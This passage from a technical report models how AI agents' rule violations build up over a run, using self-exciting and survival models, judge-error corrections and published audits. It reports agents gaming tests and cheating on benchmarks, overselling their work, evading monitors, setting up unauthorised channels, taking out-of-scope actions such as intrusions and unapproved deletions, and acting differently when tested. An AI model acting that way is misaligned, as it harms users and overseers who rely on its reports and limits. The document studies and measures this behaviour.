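μ is the baseline hazard, J is the jump in hazard at the step after a violation, and d is the fraction of the jump that survives each further step. As before, V is 1 at a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. If μ = 0.002, J = 0.06 and d = 0.9, the office agent's hazard is 0.062 one step after its first violation, 0.056 two steps after, and within 0.01 of the baseline after about 20 steps. A second violation in that time adds another 0.06 to what remains of the first jump.

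The branching ratio is the average number of further violations that one violation directly triggers. It is the sum of everything a violation adds to later hazards:

η = J + Jd + Jd² + … = J/(1 − d) = 0.06/0.1 = 0.6

The long-run rate of violations, R, follows from η. Violations occur at an average rate of R per step, and each adds η in total to later hazards, so together they add ηR to the average hazard. Since the average hazard is itself R,

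R = μ + ηR, which gives R = μ/(1 − η) = 0.002/0.4 = 0.005

*A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) gives the same derivation for attacks of pain in sickle cell disease. The formula describes a process that has been going for a long time, but an agent's run starts with no earlier violations, so the expected hazard begins at 0.002 and rises towards 0.005. The expected number of violations is 0.43 in 100 steps and 1.9 in 400. The hazard stays at the baseline until the first violation, so the chance of at least one violation is again 18% in 100 steps and 55% in 400.

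*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) describes the process as a series of families. Spontaneous violations, called "immigrants", arrive at the baseline rate, and each violation can trigger others, called its offspring. With a ratio of 0.6, one spontaneous violation leads on average to 0.6 others directly, 0.36 through those, and so on, for an average family of 2.5 including the first. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) points out that, with a constant baseline and a ratio below one, the ratio is also the share of all violations that earlier violations triggered. Spontaneous violations therefore contribute 0.002 of the office agent's long-run rate of 0.005, and triggered ones contribute 0.003.

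This average settles at a steady level only if the ratio is below one. If J is 0.1 and the ratio is exactly one, each violation directly causes one more on average, while others keep occurring independently. The expected hazard then rises by 0.0002 at every step, and the expected number of violations is 1.2 in 100 steps and 17 in 400. If the ratio is above one, the expected hazard grows exponentially until it nears its maximum of 1, with a violation at almost every step. Even then, 45% of 400-step runs would have no violations, because the ratio has no effect until the first violation.

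Yan and colleagues built a discrete-step model of this type for single agents. It combines three rates at which a failure's effect fades, then converts the result into a probability so that it stays below 1. In their fit to 950 benchmark runs, a failure added 0.075 to the failure rate at the next decision and about 0.006 at the fifth. The failures were malformed tool calls and similar execution errors, not rule violations. The researchers caution that their coefficients are not branching ratios and that hidden differences in task difficulty could also make failures cluster.

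### Jumps that never fade

A violation may stay in the agent's context for the rest of the run, so its influence might not fade. If every violation permanently adds J to the hazard, the hazard at any step is μ plus J times the number of violations so far. The expected number then satisfies

E[Nₜ₊₁] = E[Nₜ] + μ + J·E[Nₜ]

where Nₜ is the number of violations after t steps. Starting from zero, this gives

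E[Nₙ] = (μ/J)[(1 + J)ⁿ − 1]

which grows exponentially with the length of the run. A small jump is enough. With J = 0.005, a twelfth of the jump in the fading example, the expected number is 0.26 at 100 steps, 2.5 at 400 and about 21 at 800. The fading process produces only 3.9 violations in 800 steps. As with any hazard, growth has to slow down as the probability approaches 1.

A permanent jump in the hazard has no finite branching ratio, because the number of violations it triggers keeps growing as long as the run continues. In the two-state chain, the hazard also rises permanently, but only once, to 0.05, so the count eventually grows by an average of 0.05 per step. Estimating the risk of a very long run therefore requires knowing whether the first violation raises the hazard and whether later ones, such as the fifth, raise it further.

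### Groups of agents

Several researchers have proposed self-exciting models for agents that affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use one for a fleet of agents built on the same AI model, where one agent's harmful action raises the hazard for others. Their example is a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, spreading through a shared tool. A matrix replaces the single branching ratio. Each entry is the expected number of harmful actions by one agent that a harmful action by another directly triggers. The fleet has a steady long-run rate of harmful actions only if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of harmful actions eventually changes from one generation to the next.

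Nagaraj and Lee show that splitting a fleet into m isolated blocks divides the ratio by m when every agent influences every other equally. The result also requires that an agent influence itself no more than it influences any other agent, which seems unlikely if most of the influence travels through an agent's own context. Suppose that in a group of four office agents, a violation triggers 0.6 further violations by the same agent and 0.1 by each of the other three. The ratio is then 0.9, and with a baseline of 0.002 each agent's long-run rate is 0.02. Splitting the group into two pairs lowers the ratio to 0.7 and the rate to 0.0067. Separating all four agents lowers the ratio only to 0.6, because each agent still influences itself. Nagaraj and Lee also use illustrative parameters, and they describe calibration to real systems as an open problem.

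When agents work in a group, the result about first violations applies only to the group as a whole. The chance that at least one agent commits a violation still depends only on the baseline hazards. But one agent's violation can raise the hazard for another agent that has never broken a rule, so escalation within the group increases the chance that a given agent will commit a violation.

Two related models describe agent activations and hallucinations rather than rule violations. *HawkesLLM* (Deng, Ye and Xie, 2026) models the activations of text-writing agents in a simulated news cascade. The process determines which agent writes next and which earlier texts go into its prompt. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) models a hallucination score, a measure of false content, as text passes along a chain of agents. In the simplest version, each agent's score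 is a fixed multiple of the previous agent's score, plus a contribution from the original prompt and random noise. If the multiple lies between −1 and 1, the effect of one bad output dies away. Yan and colleagues report that hallucinations did weaken along the chains in that study, but factual information was also lost.

### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the models over 400 steps, using the numbers from the examples above. The chance of recovery is 0.10 per step, and the fading process has a branching ratio of 0.6. The last row counts only serious violations, assumes they do not affect later ones, and leaves out recovery. Its baseline hazard is 0.0001, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

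| Model | Chance of a first violation | Expected number | Clustering within a run | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 55% | 0.80 | None | 0.80 |
| Two states, no recovery | 55% | 6.8 | Frequent violations from the first one to the end of the run | 61 |
| Two states, with recovery | 55% | 1.2 | Short bursts, each adding half a violation on average | 2.2 |
| Self-exciting, fading jumps | 55% | 1.9 | Bursts averaging 2.5 violations, if the run is long enough | 11 |
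| Self-exciting, permanent jumps | 55% | 2.5 | Violations come faster and faster | 18 |
| Minor deviations raise the serious hazard | 45%, against 3.9% if deviations had no effect | 0.61 | Little among serious violations, which become more likely later in the run | 0.64 |

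## Getting violation counts out of agent logs

The models of constant and escalating risk differ in how many violations they predict in a run and when. Testing those predictions means turning each agent's log, a transcript of reasoning, tool calls and tool results, into a table with one row per step. Each row records the run, the task, the model, the length of the context, whether the agent could have broken the rule at that step, and whether it did. The table also needs to show how each run ended, because a run that stopped before any violation is censored. Careless choices in building the table can make a constant hazard appear to escalate.

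### Choosing the unit of exposure

A violation rate is the number of violations divided by some measure of exposure. Steps are easy to count, but many of them offer no opportunity to break the rule. Token counts are useful for studying context drift because they show how full the context is, but reading one large file can add thousands of tokens without the agent making any risky decision. Human task time, METR's measure, makes very different tasks comparable but doesn't show how often the agent could have broken a rule. Opportunities to break the rule match the risk most closely, but they take the most work to identify because someone has to decide for each step whether a violation was possible.

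Suppose the office agent spends the early part of its job looking through the shared files and does most of its deleting near the end. It has 100 opportunities to commit a violation in 400 steps, and the chance that it does so is 0.008 each time, whatever happened before.

| Steps | Opportunities | Expected violations | Rate per opportunity | Rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
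| 101–200 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 201–300 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.0020 |
| 301–400 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.0048 |

The violation rate per step rises twelvefold even though the hazard per opportunity stays constant. Violations also appear to cause further violations, because the rate per step doubles from about 0.0017 before the first violation to 0.0034 after it. This happens because most of the steps after a first violation fall in the last stretch of the run, when the agent deletes often. Dividing violations by opportunities instead of steps removes both effects.

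Labellers must be able to recognise an opportunity without knowing whether the agent broke the rule. Mouseli and Moayedi's denominator, all attempts to move or delete an existing file, meets this condition. An agent can also create its own opportunities. After one unapproved deletion it might start deleting more files, each with the same risk of a violation. The rate per opportunity would then stay flat even though the first violation led to more. An analysis should therefore report how often opportunities arise as well as how often the agent breaks the rule when they do.

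The choice of denominator also matters when counting whole runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks, looking for cheating such as searching the internet for a published solution. Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37% of passes but 15% of attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37% with an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The per-attempt figure of 15% is still about fifty times higher than NIST's, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the tasks or the thoroughness of the audits.

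### Labelling violations

A program can check some rules automatically. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules for agents in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that at every point in the run (G), a search must eventually (F) be followed by a citation. Rules can also refer to values in the log, such as file names. The office rule would require, for every deleted file, an earlier approval of that same file. A check of this kind always gives the same verdict on the same log.

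An agent breaks the approval rule at the moment it deletes the file. It cannot break the citation rule until the run ends, because it could still add the citation. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of this second type to a check after the run. If an analyst dated those violations to the final step, the hazard would appear to jump there. The analyst would also count violations in runs cut off by a step limit, where the agent might still have followed the rule. It is safer to record one outcome per run for such rules and exclude them from any analysis of timing.

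Rule checks work poorly when a violation depends on meaning, such as whether a manager's "go ahead with the old ones" covers a particular ledger. One solution is to design tasks so that violations are easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this by planting cheats that software can recognise in terminal and coding tasks. The labels for these planted cheats are reliable, but the method can't be applied to logs of ordinary work.

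For those logs, researchers often use another language model as a judge. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor that labels both whole runs and individual actions. It checks for agents going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, which is close to the definition of a violation. AISI used examples of cheating found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor misses, and it describes its rates as lower bounds. Few public examples exist for this purpose, so METR released its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), with 10,919 labelled transcripts.

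Judges are much better at recognising a bad run than at finding the step where it went wrong. *HINTBench* gave models complete records averaging 24 steps. The best model scored about 80 out of 100 at separating unsafe runs from safe ones, and about 60 at locating the risky steps, even though any answer within three steps counted as correct. Trained people scored about 90 on both tasks. (The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.)

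A timing error of three steps hardly affects a count of violations, but it can ruin an estimate of escalation. In the self-exciting example with fading jumps, over a quarter of the jump in hazard has faded after three steps. If a minor deviation and a violation are two steps apart, a three-step error can also reverse their order.

Whether the judge notices a violation may depend on where it occurs in the run. When the HINTBench records stopped at the first risky action, the best model's score for recognising unsafe runs fell from 80 to 64. The full records would be easier to classify because they often contained further risky steps, but later steps can also reveal the consequences of earlier ones. A judge might therefore miss more violations near the end of a run, where fewer steps follow, which would make the hazard seem to fall.

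Human labellers need explicit rules for deciding which step in a run counts as the violation. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) developed three such rules while testing software that blocks dangerous actions. The step must involve a concrete hazard, not just an action that looks sensitive. It must also be the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own. If the record doesn't reliably show which step that was, the run keeps its overall label but is excluded from the timing analysis.

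Three benchmarks had no labels for individual steps, so GPT-5.1 generated draft labels and two people reviewed them independently. The reviewers chose the same first hazardous step in 80% to 88% of cases, and steps at most one apart in 90% to 95%. Starting from the same draft labels may have increased their agreement. Unclear runs are probably the ones in which the agent moved into a violation gradually, so excluding them would make violations look more sudden than they are.

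### One violation or several

Suppose the office agent makes a confidential folder public at step 50 and leaves it public for the rest of the run. The agent has made one decision, but a labeller who marked a violation at every step from 50 to 400 would count 351. Any model fitted to those labels would estimate that one violation makes the next almost certain. It is better to record one violation and, separately, how long its effects lasted.

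A reasonable rule is to count a new violation when the agent takes another action that would have broken the rule even if the earlier violation had never happened. Under this rule, deleting a second ledger without approval is a new violation, but retrying the first deletion after a network error is not. Fifty separate delete commands are harder to classify, because the agent could have stopped after any of them, but its reasoning may contain only a single decision to clear the whole folder. In such cases, an analyst can report both the number of actions and the number of decisions.

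Counting one violation as several creates false escalation. Suppose the office agent decides to delete something without approval at a constant rate of 0.002 per step, but each deletion takes three tool calls in a row and the labeller counts all three. The expected count over 400 steps rises from 0.8 to 2.4. In a self-exciting model with branching ratio η, the average family contains 1/(1 − η) violations. Families of three therefore imply a branching ratio of two thirds, although no decision influenced another.

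Overlapping rules have a similar effect. Elkoussy and Perez check the order of all the tool calls in a run and the order of particular pairs, and the same mistakes tend to fail both checks. They give less weight to checks on exact computed values because an early arithmetic error can make every later value wrong. Counting each failed check as a separate violation would produce clusters in these logs even if the agent had made only one mistake.

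Merging too many violations hides real escalation. In the fading example, most of the extra risk falls within about 20 steps of a violation, so merging all violations less than 20 steps apart would remove most of the effect. Grouping violations by what the agent did is therefore safer than grouping them by time. Analysts should choose the grouping rule before looking at the results, then check whether a stricter or looser one changes the conclusion.

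### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let p be the true violation rate per step. Suppose a judge catches a share s of violations and raises a false alarm on a share f of clean steps. The rate it reports is

r = sp + f(1 − p)

If the true rate is 0.0005, the judge catches 90% of violations, and its false alarm rate is 0.1%, then r is 0.00045 + 0.0009995, or about 0.00145. This is nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false alarms. For a 400-step run with a constant hazard, using r gives a 44% chance of at least one violation, but the true chance is 18%.

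Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

In the example, (0.00145 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true rate of 0.0005. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate f. With the same reported rate, an f of 0.0012 would give a corrected rate of 0.00028, and an f of 0.0015 would give a negative number. Estimating f to within about 10% requires around 100 false alarms, which means checking roughly 100,000 clean steps by hand.

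Having people review every flagged step usually takes less work. In 100,000 steps, this judge would raise about 145 flags, and reviewers would confirm about 45. Dividing 45 by 0.9, the share of violations the judge catches, gives 50 violations, or 0.0005 per step. Estimating that share requires a separate set of known violations, such as AISI's hand-found examples or Efroni's planted cheats. Sampling unflagged steps to estimate it would be impractical, since only about one in 20,000 contains a violation.

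The judge's errors may also depend on what it has already read, which is a more serious problem for studying escalation. After seeing one unapproved deletion, a judge may flag a borderline step that it would have passed in a clean run. Suppose its false alarm rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 once it has seen a violation, while the agent's true hazard stays at 0.0005. The judge alone then causes a sevenfold increase in the reported rate, from 0.00145 to 0.0104.

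Researchers can test for this by showing the judge the same step twice, once after the original violation and once after an edited version in which the agent complied. Tian and colleagues used such edits to study agents, and the method works equally well on judges. If the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, the correction needs separate values of s and f for steps before and after a violation. Hiding all earlier steps from the judge would remove the bias, but it would also hide any approvals the agent had received.

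Judge errors that are unrelated to earlier violations tend to hide escalation. In the escalating version of the office example, the hazard rises 25-fold after the first violation. If the judge catches 90% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about a third of first flags come in runs where the agent has not yet broken a rule, so the reported rate just after the first flag is only about 11 times the rate before it.

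### When the log shows no violations

The usual 95% upper limit on a constant hazard p is the value at which the chance of n clean steps, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 3,000 steps, the true rate could be as high as 0.001 per step. At that rate, a 500-step run would have a 39% chance of at least one violation. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 149,000 steps without a violation, or roughly 300 runs of the same length.

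Steps from the same run share a task, a set of instructions and a context, so they are not independent observations. Suppose the 3,000 clean steps came from six runs of 500. The agent may break the rule almost immediately in some kinds of run and never in others. The data then amount to six observations, and as many as 39% of runs could be risky, because at that share there would still be a 5% chance of drawing six safe ones. For a 25-step job, treating the steps as independent gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the risk, but the true risk could be as high as 39%.

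Many short runs have a different weakness. Sixty clean runs of 50 steps also total 3,000 steps, and give an upper limit of about 5% on the chance of a violation in another 50-step run of the same kind. But they give no information about steps 51 to 500.

Analysts should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if several runs share one. They should also resample agents that read each other's work as a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 agents and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so each network is closer to one observation than to 256.

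Published audits often count very few events. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online, one for o3, and none for any other model it tested. These counts are too small to rank GPT-5 against o3. For a model with no cases, treating each task as one observation gives an upper limit of about 7% on the share of similar tasks in which it would find a solution online.

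### Current rates

Published rates usually count the runs that contained a violation, not the steps. Zhang's report for the research organisation Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge model checked the sessions for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a review or monitoring process without the user's permission, and for overselling, in which it makes false or misleading statements about its work. Monitor evasion is a violation in the strict sense, but overselling is one only if the agent was bound by a rule on honest reporting.

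| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the two collections, but the figures don't show whether it comes from the users, the tasks or the models. Zhang warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random part of the data. If the 0.0% means no cases at all, the true rate in sessions like Transluce's could still be up to 0.08%.

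A session counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. Because persistence is one of the criteria, severe sessions will tend to contain repeated misbehaviour, so using them to estimate escalation would bias the estimate.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system as well as crossing a forbidden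 boundary, so the rates cover more than unauthorised actions like this deletion.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide very uneven behaviour. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the 4.1% that Faisal reports for Claude Opus 5.5 (margin of error 1.2% to 7.8%). Rates also depend on the instructions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced cheating by about three quarters overall, but four models cheated more when told not to.

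A rate per run doesn't determine a rate per step. If a share U of runs contain a violation, every run has n steps, and the hazard is the same at every step of every run, then the hazard is 1 − (1 − U)^(1/n). The table applies this formula to three of the published rates, with run lengths chosen for illustration.

| Share of runs with a violation | Hazard if runs have 20 steps | If 100 steps | If 400 steps |
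|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating) | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| 1.9% (public sessions, severe monitor evasion) | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating) | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

The implied hazard per step varies about twentyfold with the assumed run length. A constant hazard would predict violations in 15% of 400-step runs if the 0.8% came from 20-step runs, but in only 0.8% if it came from 400-step runs. Rates per run also can't show whether risk rises after a first violation.

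### Models that behave differently when tested

An agent that detects a test may break fewer rules than it would in real use, or it may break more because nothing real appears to be at stake. Violation counts from tests can therefore be too low or too high. Real sessions such as Zhang's largely avoid this problem, but researchers can't repeat them under controlled conditions or be sure what the user had privately authorised.

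Another approach is to look at what the agent writes about its situation. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* compares how often Claude Opus 4 cheated when it wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation and when it wrote that it was in a real deployment. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. An odd or impossible task may make the agent both more suspicious and more likely to cheat. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down.

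An agent may also grow more suspicious during a run as it notices signs that its office is simulated, and its hazard may then drift up or down without any earlier violation. A violation could itself supply such evidence. For example, the agent might delete a ledger without approval and find that nobody complains. If it concludes that the office isn't real and keeps deleting, the first violation did raise the hazard, but it might not have the same effect in a real company, where the ledger's owner would soon complain.

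## Estimating the risk of a first violation

Survival analysis can estimate the hazard of a first violation. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a first event, such as a relapse, when some patients leave the study before the event happens. Agent logs have the same structure because many runs end before any violation.

### A life table from ten runs

Suppose an operator has logs from ten runs of the office agent, each with up to six deletions, and every deletion is an opportunity to break the approval rule. These invented logs contain far more violations than a hazard of 0.002 would produce, to keep the arithmetic simple. Five runs had a first violation, at opportunities 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6. Two runs finished the job without a violation, after opportunities 2 and 4. In another, the agent stopped after opportunity 3 and handed the job to the manager. One log ends after opportunity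 4 because the export failed, and one run reached the limit of six without a violation.

| Opportunity | Clean runs that reached it | First violations | Clean runs last observed here | Hazard | Estimated share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
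| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In this life table, the hazard at each opportunity is the number of first violations divided by the number of clean runs that reached it. A run that ended clean after opportunity 2 counts only in the first two rows. The last column is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, the product of the chances of avoiding a violation at each opportunity so far. After four opportunities it is 0.9 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.54.

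The estimate of 0.54 is rough because it comes from only ten runs, and its usual 95% confidence interval is 0.20 to 0.88. The hazards appear to rise, but a constant hazard would produce similar counts. The logs contain 5 violations in 36 opportunities, or 0.14 per opportunity. At that constant rate, we would expect about 3.75 violations in the first three rows and 1.25 in the last three, compared with the actual counts of 3 and 2.

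The table leaves out everything after a first violation, so the constant and escalating versions of the office agent would produce the same table apart from chance. A rising or flat hazard is therefore no evidence about whether one violation leads to another.

### Runs that end in other ways

The Kaplan–Meier curve implies a 73% chance of a violation within six opportunities, although only half of the runs had one. The method assumes that the finished runs, the run handed to the manager and the run whose log broke off would all have continued with the same hazard as the rest. This is reasonable for the last of these, because the agent carried on after the log broke off. But a finished job has no more deletions in it. Finishing and stopping safely are competing endings, which rule out a later violation in that run.

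The cumulative incidence is an estimate that allows for this. It multiplies the hazard at each opportunity by the chance that a run gets there still clean and still working:

1 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.55

The 0.8, for example, is the share of runs left after one in ten had broken the rule and another one in ten had finished. By the same method, 20% of runs finish, 10% stop safely, and 15% are still running at the limit without a violation. The operator can expect violations in about 55% of similar runs. The 73% is the share that would break the rule if no run could finish or stop early, and even then it is correct only if the runs that ended had the same risk as those that continued. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that no data can test this assumption.

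Estimates can be far off when this assumption fails. Suppose half of the office agent's jobs are easy, with a hazard of 0.0005 per step, and end at step 100. The other half are hard, with a hazard of 0.004 per step, and last 400 steps. If an analyst treats the end of an easy job as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives a 76% chance of a violation within 400 steps. Only 42% of runs would actually have one, or 49% if the easy jobs also lasted 400 steps. Each run's hazard is constant, but the estimated hazard doubles after step 100, from about 0.002 to 0.004, because only hard jobs remain. An analyst could mistake this increase for context drift.

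A step limit fixed in advance does not cause this bias. But if an operator halts runs that look suspicious, those runs were probably riskier than the others, so the analyst should count halting as a separate outcome.

### The competing-hazards model of loss of control

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies this approach to agents that exceed their authority. At each attempt, a run can finish its task with probability s, stop safely with probability g, or escape with probability e. An escape is an action that takes effect outside the agent's authorised scope. Otherwise the run continues. If these probabilities are constant and h = s + g + e, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

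(e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The part in brackets is the chance that the run has ended in any way, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. If the office agent has a 0.01 chance of finishing and a 0.002 chance of a violation at each step, the chance that a run ends in a violation within 400 steps is 16.5%, and it cannot exceed 16.7% at any run length. If the agent had no chance of finishing, the 400-step figure would be 55%.

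The risk depends on the sizes of e and s as well as the ratio of escapes to completions. In Bouke's example, 9% of runs escape within ten attempts when e and s are both 0.01, and 45% do when both are 0.10.

On an impossible task s is zero, so every run will eventually escape unless the agent stops or someone halts it. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Part of that drop may have come from the agent being less inclined to cheat at each attempt, rather than from stopping sooner.

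Bouke also splits e into the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Even a blocked attempt can break a rule, so the hazard of a first violation is closer to the chance of an attempt than to e.

Bouke then audited 22 incidents that developers and evaluators had reported between January 2025 and September 2026, only one of them from ordinary deployment. Six involved tasks with no permitted solution, and for nine the reports leave this unclear. (A second reader agreed with these judgements in only 55% of incidents.) In thirteen incidents the agent carried on, and in five the reports do not mention stopping. The other four show why a log needs more than one code for stopping:

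- Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions after recognising that the target was real.
- An Anthropic research model stopped only after it had broken into an unrelated system. An analysis of first violations would leave that stop out.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but a configuration error defeated the command. It tried to give up seven more times.
- In a test, a Claude 4 model reported its concerns to regulators and the media without permission, which Bouke counts as an escape.

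The environment let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. But developers have little reason to publish attempts that their controls blocked, so this fraction is a poor estimate of how often controls fail. Incident reports also omit runs without incidents, which are needed to calculate a hazard.

One incident allows a comparison between tasks. OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board during an evaluation. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents may have been more willing to break rules on unsolved tasks, or may have spent longer on them, and the ratio is consistent with both explanations.

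Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in the same audit, 79 did not distinguish running out of steps from failing. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and violations as distinct outcomes, and none published everything needed to estimate the full model.

### Hazard regression

A life table treats all runs alike. To see whether the hazard depends on the model or the length of the context, an analyst can fit a logistic regression to a table with one row per run and step. The outcome is 0 for a clean step and 1 for a first violation, after which the run has no more rows. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* codes patients the same way. The rows for a patient who dies in the third year are coded 0, 0, 1, and those for a patient still alive after three years are coded 0, 0, 0. The ten office runs give 36 rows, five of which contain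 a 1.

The model is

ln[hᵢₜ/(1 − hᵢₜ)] = αₜ + βxᵢₜ

where hᵢₜ is the hazard in run i at step t, xᵢₜ is a covariate such as context length, and β is its effect. The αₜ are step effects, which together form the baseline. Without covariates, the fitted hazards are the same as in the life table. At a step with no violations, αₜ has no finite estimate. Most steps of a long run are like this, so analysts usually group steps into blocks or fit a smooth curve.

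If the baseline αₜ is flat, the hazard of a first violation stays constant after adjusting for the covariates. If αₜ rises from −6.2 to −5.5, the hazard doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. If the rise disappears when the analyst adds context length, context drift is a plausible explanation. But steps and context usually grow together, so the regression can separate their effects only if some runs reach the same step with much shorter contexts, for instance after a reset. A falling baseline may mean that agents become less likely to break the rule as a run continues, or only that the riskiest runs had early violations and so dropped out of the data for later steps.

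e^β is an odds ratio. When violations are rare, it is close to the ratio of hazards, so an odds ratio of 3 raises a hazard of 0.002 to just under 0.006. The same odds ratio raises a hazard of 0.5 to only 0.75. Covariates must contain only what was known before the step. This excludes the total length of a run, which depends on when the run ended.

### The Weibull shape parameter

The Weibull model summarises the baseline's direction in one number, the shape k:

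h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over the run if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. Each doubling of t multiplies the hazard by 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the hazard falls by 24% if k = 0.6 and rises by 41% if k = 1.5. If 18% of the office agent's 100-step runs contain a violation, the Weibull model predicts violations in 37% of 400-step runs with k = 0.6, 55% with k = 1, and 80% with k = 1.5.

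For task failure, Ord reports a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Zhao's objection about mixtures of tasks applies to both figures. Extrapolating such a curve to very low risks is also unreliable. According to Ord, the Weibull model and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull model's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long.

A single shape parameter also cannot describe a hazard that changes direction, such as one that starts high, falls and then rises again.

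### Twenty steps of waiting

Bogdanov and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves and hazard regression to analyze 84,540 runs of their waiting game by eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The event was a model taking the smaller reward, which broke no rule, and there were no competing endings.

Averaged over the experimental conditions, 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step and 17.6% took it at some point. If the hazard had stayed at 6.2% per step, 72% would have taken it within 20 steps. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step.

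Bogdanov and colleagues sorted most of the models into three groups by the shape of their hazard. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 had an early spike, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral had both early and late peaks. The evidence for a flat hazard is weak for GPT-4o-mini, which had only 15 classified early claims, fewer than one per step. Each model's curve also pools 64 conditions with very different risks. The odds of taking the reward at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. An early spike could therefore occur partly because the most impatient characters take the reward first and leave the sample.

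*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), the same team's study of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, shows that summary figures can be misleading. Agents that could not see their peers' choices had 0.78 times the odds of taking the reward at each step compared with agents that could, but nearly the same share waited to the end (76.3% and 75.4%, respectively). Across all eight models the odds ratio was 0.99, so the effect does not appear to be general.

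Manakina and colleagues also report that the median time to take the reward was 14.8 steps. Yet 12.5% of agents took it at the first step and only 24.1% ever took it, so more than half of those that took it did so at the first step. The researchers probably counted agents that never took the reward as if they had taken it at the end of the run, a mistake that a life table avoids.

### Wrong answers under pressure

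*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied a task error, the first wrong answer a model gave when challenged. Nine models, since superseded, answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed. The researchers measured how much the meaning of the user's message changed from one turn to the next, which they called drift, and kept a running total of it.

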